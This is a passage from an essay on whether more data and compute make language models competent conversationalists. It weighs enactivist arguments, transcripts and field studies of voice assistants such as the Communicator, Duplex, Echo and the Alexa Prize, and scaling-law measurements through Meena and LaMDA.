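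Part of the argument survives, because talking is an activity too. A model that produces "First or second class?" has made a move in selling stamps, and its training data contain many such moves along with the replies they received. In greetings and apologies, the words are most of the activity. The idea works better still for a model connected to software, where certain outputs start a search or book a flight. Those outputs stand for things the system can do, though the word "stamp" still has no such link to stamps. *The Singleton Fallacy*, a 2021 defence of language models, similarly holds that text is obviously enough for structural knowledge of language, but that carrying out instructions in the world obviously requires motor skills as well.

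### The failures Wallis still expects

Wallis expects models to fail where people rely on bodily experience. He says that models think glue on pizza is a good idea because they have never tasted glue, whereas a person who tasted it forty years ago can still recall the experience. This is a poor example, because a person who had never tasted glue could have learned from reading not to put it on pizza. The advice became famous in 2024 when Google's AI search summaries gave it, apparently repeating an old Reddit joke, so the error came from relying on a bad source.

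Hollander, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, provides better evidence. He gave models the instructions people had followed when rating how strongly they experience various concepts through the senses and the body. He compared the two sets of ratings and concluded that the models struggled. He suggests training models further on sensorimotor data, which treats the problem as a gap in the data rather than a permanent barrier.

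Wallis also expects models to fail where they lack a cognitive tool, a sequence of activities that a culture teaches because it works. For example, people add large numbers by reusing small sums they learned by heart. Wallis notes that language models could once add two and three but not 21,412,717 and three, a failure current models no longer have. His other example comes from the conversation analysts Saul Albert and Elizabeth Stokoe. A model may correctly state that Charles is a king and help customers with a company website, yet be unable to help King Charles use a health service website without social awkwardness. Wallis recommends studying how people handle such situations to find the missing tools.

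More data of the right kind might supply the missing tools, so this part of his position is close to the broad scaling claim. It is also hard to test, because almost any mistake can be attributed to a missing tool afterwards. The idea is informative only if someone predicts in advance which tools are missing.

### Enactivists who reject the comparison

Other enactivists reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, attribute inflated claims about language models to two false assumptions. One is that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture. The other is that data can contain all of it. They regard language as a way of acting, and they name three features of it that models lack:

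- Embodiment: a speaker acts with a particular body that has a history.
- Participation: the people in a conversation regulate it together, and it changes them.
- Precariousness: the conversation can go wrong in ways that matter to the speaker.

They illustrate this with algospeak, the code words people use online to avoid having their posts removed, such as "unalive" for "kill". A model can copy these words and invent new ones if asked, but it has no posts of its own to protect and is not trying to reach friends.

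Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, calls the article "really wrong, but wrong in some interesting ways" and replies in *Large Language Models (LLMs)* that he knows nobody who holds the two assumptions. The scaling claim does not depend on them either, since a learner can manage without complete data. The three missing features are therefore the more serious part of the case.

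Those features come from a wider theory. In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher argue that language is a new way of being embodied rather than an additional skill. On their account, people become who they are partly by taking over each other's words. Someone who borrows a colleague's phrase for ending meetings feels at first that they are imitating her, but later they become a person who talks that way.

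Elena Cuffari has since applied the theory to chatbots in *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026). The paper starts from participatory sense-making, in which people produce meaning together that none of them controls. A class discussion, for example, may arrive at an idea that belongs to no single student. Participatory sense-making requires at least two autonomous agents. Barandiaran and Almendros had already concluded in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that language models are not autonomous, because people have to keep them in existence and they have no norms of their own. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of error that engineers chose.

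Cuffari and colleagues compare a chatbot with a friend who is hearing about the same problem for the eleventh time. The friend may get tired, worry, or look for a tactful way to disagree, while a chatbot can keep the same tone throughout. They conclude that the user does all the work of making sense of the exchange, which they call susceptive sense-making. They cite research by Rasenberg, Fischer and Dingemanse on early ChatGPT users, some of whom opened with a remark such as "this is not a task" and got a long, useless answer before they had finished setting up their request. This shows that users did extra work, but not that the chatbot's lack of autonomy caused it. A model could learn to wait for the rest of a request without acquiring norms of its own.

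Enactivist vocabulary does not settle the matter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also uses participatory sense-making, but describes prompting as an act in which person and model influence each other, even though the model has no intentions. According to *Post-Cognitivism and the Indissoluble Bonding of Languaging, Embodiment, and Thinking* (2025), enactivists also still lack a coherent account of how words have content.

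### Does anything have to be at stake?

One reply is that enactivists drew their conditions from living things without showing that language requires them. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) defines agents by how they are embedded in their environments, without requiring life or consciousness, and leaves open whether language models qualify. People do not choose all their norms either, since hunger comes from evolution and manners from their parents. An enactivist can answer that hunger has become a child's own concern, because the child suffers without food, whereas a high training loss does not harm a model.

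*Sense-Making Reconsidered* presses enactivists harder. They had long held that only a system with the perspective of a living being could have this kind of linguistic competence. Language models now have it, so either they make sense of the world without a living body, or the competence never required sense-making. The article recommends the first option, accepting the models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. An enactivist who prefers the second has to explain why human language should depend on lived experience if a machine can manage without it. Both options grant the models considerable conversational competence, so neither supports an argument that scaling must fail at conversation.

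In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turned the three features into criteria that an artificial system can meet. The system must have a continuing body, real or simulated, whose state limits what it can do. It must take part in exchanges in which each side's signs change what the other does later. Its own actions must also affect whether it can continue. A chatbot with no memory between conversations meets none of these criteria, while a personal assistant that remembers its user meets the second.

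Chen and Chen found six existing systems that meet all three. In one of them, DECIDE-SIM, four agents built on language models lose power every turn and shut down permanently when it reaches zero. They can talk to negotiate transfers of power. Chen and Chen also built an agent that learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it. When they reset its body so that damage no longer lasted, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected its survival. This is unsurprising, since the reset removed the link between the two.

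Their classification is more revealing than the experiment. The same language model could fail every criterion in a chat window and meet them all in a simulation where its battery runs down. Its skill with language would come from the same training in both cases, so precariousness in this sense cannot explain the skill. Enactivists may well object that a simulated battery running down does not put a life in danger. They would then have to explain what kind of danger would count and how it would improve the system's output.

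### Conversation with only one person in it

Denis (2026) argues in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* that talking to a chatbot is real conversation, without claiming that the machine is conscious or understands what is said. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a computer really multiplies numbers, and a chess program makes real moves. Denis thinks conversation is like multiplication and chess. It takes place when turns address someone, respond to what came before, and can change the direction of the exchange. Reading a book isn't conversation, even if it changes the reader's mind, because the book can't respond to objections.

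In one of Denis's examples, a researcher asks a chatbot for a source and gets a reference to a work that does not exist. The researcher checks it, complains, and gets a revised answer. Denis counts this as a real conversation, whether or not the answers are true, because it contains a request, a reply, an objection and a revision.

Denis considers an objection close to Schlangen's point about responsibility. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment, and the objection is that a chatbot takes on none. Denis accepts the difference. He says a chatbot offers interactional reciprocity, in which each turn affects the next, but that this does not establish normative reciprocity, in which both sides answer for what they say.

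Denis's conditions are easy to meet. A pipeline assistant that asks where the caller wants to fly and then uses the answer meets most of them. So his argument may show that a conversation took place, but it is little help in judging how well the machine conversed. His position is also closer to that of Cuffari and colleagues than it first appears. They all hold that the exchange has real effects on the user and deny that the model is a second subject. They disagree mainly about how much the exchange resembles ordinary conversation.

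### Whether feedback training is learning through use

The child in Wittgenstein's example learns language by fetching things a bricklayer wants, whereas a model in its first stage of training predicts recorded words and nobody responds to what it produces. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats this as the central difference and argues that a system can match the regularities of human language without taking part in the use, correction and uptake that give them significance. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan similarly argued that infants acquire language by interacting with a community and a shared world, while a language model predicts which words are likely to come next. He added that this holds even after training on human feedback.

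Later stages of training supply some of what is missing, depending on the feedback. Human ratings are a kind of correction, but a rater only compares replies and loses nothing by preferring the wrong one, unlike a bricklayer who calls for a slab, gets a block and cannot carry on building.

Training on outcomes is closer to the builders' game. In *Playpen* (2025), language models learn by playing dialogue games with each other. Unlike ordinary rating-based rewards, the training signal from these games reflects both whether a reply is appropriate and how far it advances the game towards its goal. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how models can also receive feedback in words. Some systems use this feedback only to improve the current attempt, and others use it to change the model itself. A customer who hears "Sorry?" at the counter can do both, by repeating the request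 more clearly and remembering to speak up next time.

Signals can even acquire regular uses with no human language to start from. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents trained by reward developed a shared code because their task required coordination. The paper argues that the code meets Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game, including a public distinction between correct and incorrect use.

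Training on outcomes therefore counts as learning through use in the sense that matters to Wallis, since reward connects an utterance to what it achieves. Shanahan's description fits such a model less well, because the training favours words that work over words that people would probably have written. The model still differs from a child in that it has already learned most of its language from text, so the feedback adjusts an ability that the child has to build. A deployed model's weights also usually stay fixed while it talks to a user, so a correction affects only the current conversation and perhaps some stored notes. An enactivist who requires both sides to change would not count that as participation. If this training succeeds, it also supports only the broad scaling claim.

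### What could separate these positions

An experiment could test Wallis's account of text. Researchers would choose a practice that people rarely write about, such as how a receptionist tells a waiting room that the doctor is running late. They would give one copy of a model written descriptions of the practice, give a second the same amount of text as transcripts, and let a third practise with people and learn from the outcomes. If the first copy did about as well as the third, that would support Wallis's 2024 hypothesis and the narrow scaling claim. If only the third became competent, the behaviour-first view could still be right, but text would be a poor substitute for taking part. *Playpen* compares imitation with interactive learning, but in games with fixed rules.

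Researchers could also partly test whether stakes matter. They could put the same model into two versions of a simulation like DECIDE-SIM, one in which shutdown is permanent and one in which every agent starts afresh each round. The model would be able to learn from experience in both, and judges who did not know which version they were seeing would rate how well it noticed and repaired misunderstandings. If the model did better with lasting stakes, Birhane and McGann would have evidence that precariousness matters for conversational competence. If the stakes made no difference, they could still hold that a linguistic agent needs something to lose, and no transcript could refute this because they do not accept fluent output as evidence of agency.

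## Transcripts and field studies of voice systems before language models

Older evidence comes from recordings of people using voice systems that companies and laboratories built before language models. Wallis had such systems in mind when he called the scaling claim tired. The recordings show where conversations broke down and often why, but it is harder to tell from them whether more data would have helped.

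### The Communicator calls

In the DARPA Communicator project, people phoned automated travel agents to arrange flights, hotels and hire cars. The researchers wanted to know whether a driver on the highway could do this by voice alone. Eight organisations, including AT&T, IBM and MIT, supplied systems, and the 2001 collection contains transcripts of 1,684 calls. A survey asked callers how far they agreed with the statement "I would like to use this system regularly":

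| Agree completely | Mostly agree | No opinion | Mostly disagree | Disagree completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 325 | 196 | 233 | 390 |

Another 37 surveys were incomplete. Of the 1,314 answers, 47% were negative and 38% positive. In a paper first published in 2008, Wallis returned to the calls and wrote that "over a quarter" of them left the user not wanting to use the system regularly. That figure matches only the callers who completely disagreed that they would want to.

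Wallis looked for sanctions, such as swearing, to find out what had gone wrong. He reasoned that people swear at a machine when it has done something odd and failed to account for it, so an analyst can work backwards from the swear word. About 2% of callers in another project had become recognisably annoyed, so he expected around thirty abusive calls, but he found three with clear swear words. Wallis suspects that the callers behaved well because they knew researchers would be listening.

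He then searched for "start over", which people rarely say to each other. It occurred in 239 calls, or 14%, and one caller said it 13 times. This is a rough measure of trouble, because at least one system began its calls by telling people to say "start over" if they got confused, so some callers were just following instructions. Wallis also found that speech recognition errors were a big factor. He chose two calls for close study because something else seemed to have gone wrong in them. Two calls can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it was.

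### Duluth and British Airways

In the first call, a woman asked to fly from Duluth, Minnesota, to Chicago. The speech recogniser misrecognised "Duluth" as "Toulouse", and the system asked when she wished to leave Toulouse. She apparently heard "Duluth" and gave a date in November. She began to correct the date, but the system had already moved on to the time of day. When she said nothing, it repeated its question in the same words. Later it asked whether she was leaving from "Toulouse Minnesota", and she said yes. It then said that no records satisfied her request and asked if she would like to leave on a different date. "No!" she said, her voice rising. The system offered to start over. She named the two cities again, and it again asked when she wished to leave Toulouse.

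Wallis thinks she was indignant because the system had been rude. People who have to give a disappointing answer usually hesitate, apologise or explain. The system gave her the bad news bluntly and followed it with a question that limited her options. Wallis suggests it could have mentioned that Toulouse flights go through London or Paris, which would have exposed the misunderstanding, or said it had no matching flights, added "Umm", and let her speak. She was unlikely to change the subject, so whatever she said next would probably have helped with the booking.

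Wallis argues that this call's failure cannot be blamed on poor speech recognition, because the caller misheard the same word. But if the system had recognised "Duluth" correctly, it would not have said "Toulouse", and she would not have misheard it. Better recognition would have prevented this failure, though it would not have given the system a way to recover from other mistakes, which people also make. A human travel agent might have questioned whether there was a Toulouse in Minnesota.

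The second call is better evidence for Wallis's argument. A man wanted to fly from Atlanta to London in the early evening. The system found one flight, on United, and asked if that would be OK. He said he preferred British Airways. The system had no British Airways flights, so it offered United again, and he said no. He asked about an earlier flight on British Airways. The system again had none, but it found 14 earlier flights on other airlines and began offering them one at a time. After the first, he asked whether it had any British Airways flights at all. It did not, and it offered him the second flight on the list. "No, give me the original," he said. The system offered him the third flight. He told it to go back, and it went back one question. He then gave up and asked to start over.

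The recogniser coped with nearly everything he said, failing only when he ran the words "start over" together. Wallis's explanation is that the caller had put the booking on hold. He didn't believe that nobody at British Airways flew to London, so he was exploring the database to find out why the system said so. Meanwhile he was still considering the United flight, although he had turned it down once, and "the original" meant that flight. The system treated each of his questions as a new search and picked up only the "no" from his last request. (Wallis presumes that it listed only American-owned airlines, but the third flight it offered was on Air Canada.)

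Companies at the time called a system "mixed initiative" if callers could give a detail, such as the date, before being asked for it. This caller needed a system that could follow him to a different topic, keep the first one open, and detect when he came back to it. Training the recogniser on a million more calls would not have given the system that ability. The transcripts don't show whether a different kind of system could have learned it from the same calls.

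### Google Duplex on the telephone

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that phones restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025), in *The conversational action test*, tested how well Duplex does what human callers do. In their test, the analyst takes one practice at a time, such as opening a call, works out from human calls what counts as success, and checks whether the machine achieves it. The researchers transcribed five complete Duplex calls and several fragments, and compared them with human calls to doctors' surgeries, vets, a university and other services.

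Duplex opened calls competently, returning the greeting and giving its reason for calling in the usual place. In three of the calls, it answered the restaurant's or shop's greeting with "Hello?" The person said hello again, and Duplex continued as if the call had just begun. Human callers also say "Hello?" when they are unsure whether anyone has heard them. Saying it also gives a machine a convenient way to get past an opening it could not handle.

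Duplex's developers had said that sounds like "um" could cover processing delays. But human callers often say "um" just before giving their reason for calling, even when they have no difficulty speaking. Duplex often put its "um" in the same place, even when an exchange of hellos or an announcement that Google was recording the call had delayed the request. Few people know about this habit, and Albert and colleagues suggest that Duplex may have picked it up from large numbers of recorded calls. If so, Duplex learned a conversational practice from data that no designer had thought to write down, which slightly supports the scaling claim. However, the researchers did not have access to the training process, and they also found other uses of "um" that seemed out of place.

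Duplex was weaker at repair. One restaurant worker misheard "Wednesday the seventh" and asked, "For seven people?" Duplex correctly replied that the booking was for four people but did not point out that seven was the date, so the worker had to ask when the booking was for. Another worker interrupted a phone number with "wait wait, can you start over?" and Duplex began again with "The number is" instead of repeating only the digits. A third asked, "Sorry, what day?" and Duplex gave both the day of the week and the date. Albert and colleagues see all three replies as insensitive to exactly what the worker had asked. That fairly describes the first reply, but a helpful person could easily have given the other two, and all three conversations moved on without further trouble.

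The bigger problem is that Google had published most of the recordings to promote or explain Duplex, and had no reason to publish its worst calls. Someone also seems to have edited the recordings, since the names of most of the businesses are missing. Albert and colleagues cite a 2019 newspaper report that people in a call centre placed up to a quarter of the booking calls, and that Duplex passed calls to a human operator when it failed. Five selected successes can show that Duplex could open a call or answer a request for repair, but they provide very little evidence of how often it did.

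The study also shows how little it can take to keep a telephone conversation going. Albert and colleagues compare Duplex with Lenny, a program that wastes telemarketers' time by playing 16 recorded remarks in the voice of an elderly man. Lenny has no speech recognition and waits for the caller to stop talking. Now and then it asks whether the caller is still there, much as Duplex says "Hello?", and telemarketers keep talking to it. A smooth call is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and the moments when someone needs a repair are better evidence of whether a system understands.

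### Fourteen regular users

Phone assistants had to handle a much wider range of requests than Duplex. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 people who had used such an assistant regularly for at least a month. The interviews took place between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten people used Apple's Siri, five used Google Now, and one used Microsoft's Cortana, including two who used both Siri and Google Now. Nine were men, and twelve described themselves as British.

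Most users had started playfully, by asking for jokes or songs. When they moved on to real tasks, they learned to speak differently. They dropped words, avoided colloquial phrases, slowed down, and sometimes changed their accent. One man said "Siri, can you tell me what the weather's like today" in private, but used only a few keywords in the street. If a task failed between two and six times, most people stopped trying it. They continued to use the assistant for the weather, alarms and reminders, mainly when their hands were busy. Many would not let it phone anyone because they feared an awkward conversation with the wrong person.

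The assistants were particularly bad at follow-up questions. A user who had just heard today's weather asked about tomorrow's, and Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Luger and Sellen conclude that the assistants' jokes made matters worse by suggesting an intelligence that the assistants didn't have. Users with little technical knowledge expected more and often blamed themselves when something failed. Half the participants said they did not know what their assistant could do.

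Fourteen interviews are enough to identify the kinds of trouble people have, but too few for percentages to mean much. Four of the five women said the assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, and the men reported this less consistently, yet Luger and Sellen also report finding no meaningful differences between the sexes. They chose regular users, which left out most of the people who had tried an assistant and abandoned it. They also relied on what users remembered, which may differ from what users did.

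### An Echo at the dinner table

Recordings from people's homes don't rely on what people remember. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues gave five households an Amazon Echo and a recorder for a month. Each time the recorder detected the word "Alexa", it saved the previous minute of sound and recorded at least one more. This produced over six hours of audio containing 883 requests. The published analysis concentrates on a family of four, the Kents, who had owned their Echo for about a week.

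Susan wanted to play a music quiz over dinner on Mother's Day. She spoke to the Echo while telling her son to finish his food, and her husband Carl made remarks in the pause she left after "Alexa". The others went quiet so the Echo could hear. Her daughter Emma said "She didn't like that" when the Echo did not respond.

Later Susan asked, "Alexa, set us a family quiz." The Echo replied that it could not find the answer to the question it had heard, though she had given it an instruction. Emma tried "set a family quiz" and got much the same reply. Her brother added "please", and the Echo said that it could not understand the question. Finally Carl said "enable family quiz", and the Echo asked whether they wanted to enable a game called Neil Family Quiz. Susan said yes.

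The word "set" probably caused the trouble. Three people in a row had kept it because nothing in the replies suggested that it was wrong. A person who didn't understand would normally hint at the problem, for instance by asking "Set a what?" Porcheron and colleagues therefore recommend that designers treat each reply as something the user relies on to work out what to say next.

They also argue that "conversational interface" is the wrong name for such a device, because operating the Echo was one of the things the family did during a conversation. They reach this conclusion partly because they had decided beforehand not to analyse the Echo as a participant. On Denis's broader definition, some of these exchanges might count as conversation, though not as competent conversation.

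The Kents' behaviour also supports Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about using recordings from Siri and Alexa as training data. Luger and Sellen's users had taught themselves to speak in keywords, and the Kents tried one command word after another. A system could learn from the Kents that "set" may mean "enable", but the recordings would contain few examples of ordinary conversation addressed to the device.

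### What the logs show

Companies' usage logs cover far more requests than any researcher could transcribe. *Understanding the Long-Term Use of Smart Speaker Assistants* (Bentley et al., 2018) analysed 65,499 interactions with Google Home speakers in 88 homes over an average of 110 days, or about seven a day per home. *Music, Search, and IoT* (Ammari et al., 2019) added 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa devices and interviews with 19 users. It found that people mostly played music, looked things up and controlled household devices such as lights. The two studies agree about Google Home partly because they used the same Google logs.

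A log is good evidence of what people ask a device to do, but it doesn't show what they would have asked if they had expected the device to manage it. Someone who gave up on follow-up questions in the first week leaves months of successful requests for music and timers, so their log might look like a satisfied customer's.

Beneteau, Guan and colleagues (2020) placed an Echo Dot, a smaller version of the speaker, with ten families for a month to study which features the families knew about and how they discovered them. *Assumptions Checked* raises the possibility that people use an assistant for only a few things partly because they have never learned what else it can do. If so, even a much more capable assistant could produce a log full of alarms and weather reports.

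### Saying "huh?" to Siri and Google Assistant

*An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez, 2023) reports a scripted test of Siri and Google Assistant in which the researchers deliberately caused communication problems. In one task, they made requests that ended in unintelligible noise. In another, they made requests that needed more information, such as "Set a reminder", waited for the assistant to ask for it, and replied "huh?" They ran both tasks in English and Spanish, and the second used ten requests per assistant in each language.

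A person who hears "huh?" after asking a question normally repeats the question. Google Assistant did this for only one of the ten English requests, asking again how long the timer should run before eventually cancelling it. It created a reminder, a calendar event and a list called "huh", and added "huh" to the shopping list. When it asked whom to call or write to, it searched the user's contacts for a similar name. Siri also saved "huh" as a reminder, but in English it most often directed the user to Apple's website to learn about Siri. In Spanish, Siri did better, and usually repeated its question or said that it had not understood.

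The likely reason is the design of the forms. A reminder can consist of any words, so "huh" fits the slot, but a timer needs a length of time, so the assistant asks again. If this is right, Google Assistant's one good response was a side effect of checking for a number, and it had no general way to recognise that a user hadn't heard or understood the question.

Both assistants did better when they could not make out the user's words than when the user could not make out theirs. When asked for the capital of a place whose name was unintelligible, Google Assistant replied, "What is the capital of what?", as a person might. But when asked in the same task for directions to a street whose name was unintelligible, it gave directions to the user's home.

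Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez conclude that Google Assistant tries to keep the dialogue going at any cost, whereas Siri readily admits failure. Their conclusion relies on counting literal interpretations as "positive" strategies, so adding "huh" to a shopping list counts in the assistant's favour. The replies are more informative than the totals. The test was small, and the researchers did not put the same requests to people, but one reply that saves "huh" as a reminder is enough to show that the assistant misunderstood.

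### The Alexa Prize

Amazon knew that Alexa could not hold a conversation, and in 2016 it announced a contest to change that. In the Alexa Prize, university teams built "socialbots" that chatted with Alexa users about popular topics. The goal was a coherent and engaging conversation lasting 20 minutes, with a million-dollar research grant for the university whose team achieved it. In the finals, judges listened to conversations and rated them out of five. Amazon announced these results for the winners of the first four contests:

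| Year | Winner | Average rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s |
| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s |
| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.81 | 7 min 37 s |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |

None of the winners reached the goal. The longest average conversation was about 70% of the target length, and the highest-rated winner had the shortest conversations. The judges changed between contests, so it is risky to read a trend into four results.

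The socialbots are a useful comparison because their designers did not have to sort every remark into one of Alexa's commands. The bots combined hand-written dialogue with retrieved text and, in the later contests, replies from fairly small language models. Their results suggest that removing the list of commands was not enough to make Alexa good at conversation. But the student teams had limited computing power, so the results are weak evidence of how a much larger model would have performed.

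### What the builders thought

Boris Katz of MIT, whose 1980s system START answered questions in ordinary English and contributed ideas to later voice assistants, did not believe that more data would be enough. He told Knight (2019), in *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*, that he was proud of programs like Siri and Alexa but almost embarrassed by them, because they were "so incredibly stupid". He thought that machine learning does well with language because people keep saying the same things, and that it "will not solve the problem of real understanding". He argued that babies learn to talk by seeing and touching the things that people around them are talking about, not from an encyclopedia left in the crib.

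Katz gave an example of what machines could not do, a sentence about a book that doesn't fit in a red box "because it is too small", which is a version of the trophy and suitcase puzzle. Before the end of that year, RoBERTa, with some extra training, was solving most such puzzles. Katz was right about the assistants people had in their homes, but he underestimated what could be learned from text.

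Rohit Prasad, head scientist of Amazon's Alexa group, spoke about the same limits that month. According to MIT Technology Review's *Alexa needs a robot body to escape the confines of today's AI*, people had bought over 100 million Echo products by then, yet follow-up questions or a misplaced "umm" still easily confused Alexa. The software could use the customer's location, the time of day, every question they had ever asked, and the requests of other people in the same city. For example, if enough people nearby were playing a cover of a song, Alexa might predict the customer wanted it too.

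Prasad said that this information was not enough, because some requests require common sense. The only way to make an assistant really smart, he said, was to "give it eyes and let it explore the world". Language models have since learned to hold long written conversations without a body, so "only" was too strong. Still, Prasad had access to one of the world's largest collections of spoken requests and didn't think that more of them would solve the problem, so he is a poor example of the engineers Wallis was complaining about.

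### Was the Echo a fair test?

These studies each examined finished systems over a short period, usually without any information about how much data was used to build them. None was a fair test of the scaling claim, which would require giving one design more data and computation and measuring whether its conversation improved.

The Echo would also probably have stopped improving at some point, however much data it had. In a pipeline assistant, data can improve the speech recogniser and the classifier that sorts requests into intents. If Amazon had made both perfect, the Echo would have recognised "set us a family quiz" as a request to open a quiz, and the Kents would have started playing at once. But a classifier can only choose from the intents on its list. If no designer has provided for a user who did not hear the question, even a perfect classifier has no correct intent to choose for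 "huh?" To handle "give me the original", designers would have had to write an intent and also build a component that keeps track of which offers are still open.

The order of improvement fits this explanation. Speech recognition learns from recordings, and it got much better between 2001 and 2023. Follow-up questions and repair depended largely on what designers had written, and they caused trouble in 2001, in Luger and Sellen's interviews, in Prasad's remarks and in the 2023 test. Data seems to have helped where systems were designed to learn from it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the systems differed in many other ways and the researchers were looking for different things.

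Another possible explanation is that Amazon could have built a system that conversed better but saw little profit in it, since customers mainly wanted music and timers. The logs are not enough to test this, because customers might have asked for more if the Echo had been able to do more. The Alexa Prize is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation, since Amazon paid for attempts at open conversation and the teams still fell short. Their results don't show whether they needed better designs, more data or bigger models.

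The Echo's record counts against one form of the narrow claim, the promise that a pipeline assistant would learn to converse if its makers kept collecting data. Amazon had sold over 100 million devices, and its head scientist still considered the data insufficient. Wallis had good reason to be tired of that promise. But the Echo provides little evidence about language models, because more training data can change what a language model produces, while in a pipeline assistant it mainly changes which prepared response the user gets. To find out what scale adds, researchers have to train models of the same design at different sizes and on different amounts of data.

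## Measurements of what data and compute add

In one of the first systematic comparisons, around 2020, a team led by the physicist Jared Kaplan trained language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. Larger models and more text improved prediction so regularly that a simple formula could describe the gains. Companies then asked people to rate how well larger models conversed, and those ratings were less regular.

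### A scaling law with numbers

Researchers use a number called the loss to measure how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability. The researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate", does the same for the other tokens in the text, and averages the results. A probability of 0.5 for "chocolate" gives that token a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.05 gives it a loss of 3.0.

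The best-known scaling formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

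DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power of 0.34, or about 0.083. The data term, calculated the same way, is 0.163. Adding both terms to E gives a loss of 1.94. The table compares this with the formula's predictions for the same model with more data and for Gopher, DeepMind's earlier, larger model.

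| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| With 10 times the data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| With 100 times the data | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 0.083 | 0.045 | 1.82 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

The first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.08 and the second by only 0.04. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14.4%. Ten times the data would raise this to 15.6%, and an infinitely large model with infinite data would reach only 18.5%. The table also shows that a larger model cannot make up for a lack of data. Gopher took roughly as much computation to train as Chinchilla and had four times as many parameters, but it predicted text less well.

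The constants hold only for one model design and one kind of text. Researchers at Epoch AI re-estimated them in 2024 and got somewhat different values, so the example shows the shape of the curve more reliably than its exact height.

### Why better prediction may not mean better conversation

A shopkeeper who is asked "Do you sell stamps?" could reasonably reply "First or second class?", "How many?" or "Sorry, we've just run out". A model cannot reliably predict which reply this shopkeeper chose, so its loss on the reply will be substantial however well it understands the question.

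The loss is also an average over every token, so a model could have a low average loss and still fail on short turns like "give me the original", which the caller needed the Communicator system to understand. Users want helpful replies, but training on prediction favours what people would probably write next, which may be rude or mistaken.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter "Z". Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any word with a "Z" in it, yet most people who talked to it would probably not notice anything wrong.

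None of this rules out a close link between loss and conversation in practice. Whether there is one is an empirical question.

### Meena

Google tested the link with Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues had people judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit almost any remark. A reply about Roger Federer is also specific. A chatbot's score was the average of the percentage of its replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

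Adiwardana and colleagues trained several versions of the chatbot Meena and found that those with lower perplexity got higher scores. Differences in perplexity accounted for about 93% of the variation in the scores. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 (a loss of about 2.3) and scored 72%, while people scored 86%. They suggested that a chatbot might reach the human score if its perplexity could be lowered further.

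This was good evidence for the narrow scaling claim because it concerned conversation directly, and the model had no list of intents and no training on human ratings. But the versions of Meena all belonged to one family, so the link might not hold between models of different designs. The two questions also covered only part of conversational competence. A specific and sensible reply about Federer can be false, and the judges did not rate how well the chatbot repaired misunderstandings.

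The researchers also raised Meena's score from 72% to 79% without changing its loss, by adjusting how it chose among possible replies and filtering out repetition. This closed half of the gap to the human score, so even the Meena results give some support to the broad claim over the narrow one.

### LaMDA

*LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (2022), by Romal Thoppilan and colleagues, describes Google's next major chatbot and shows more clearly where size was not enough. The researchers trained models with 2 billion to 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and other web text. Raters judged whether the replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and whether reliable sources supported their factual claims.

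Larger models gave better replies by the first three standards, but size alone improved safety and factual support less. The researchers therefore had people label several thousand dialogues and trained LaMDA further on the labels. LaMDA learned to score its own candidate replies, so software could discard the ones LaMDA rated unsafe and choose the highest-scoring reply from the rest.

To check its factual claims, LaMDA learned to use a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one example, it drafts a reply that gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. The search system returns 35, and LaMDA corrects the reply before the user sees it. More training text from the same period would not have prevented this mistake, because Nadal's age keeps changing. With this training and these tools, sources supported about 73% of the largest model's replies that made factual claims.

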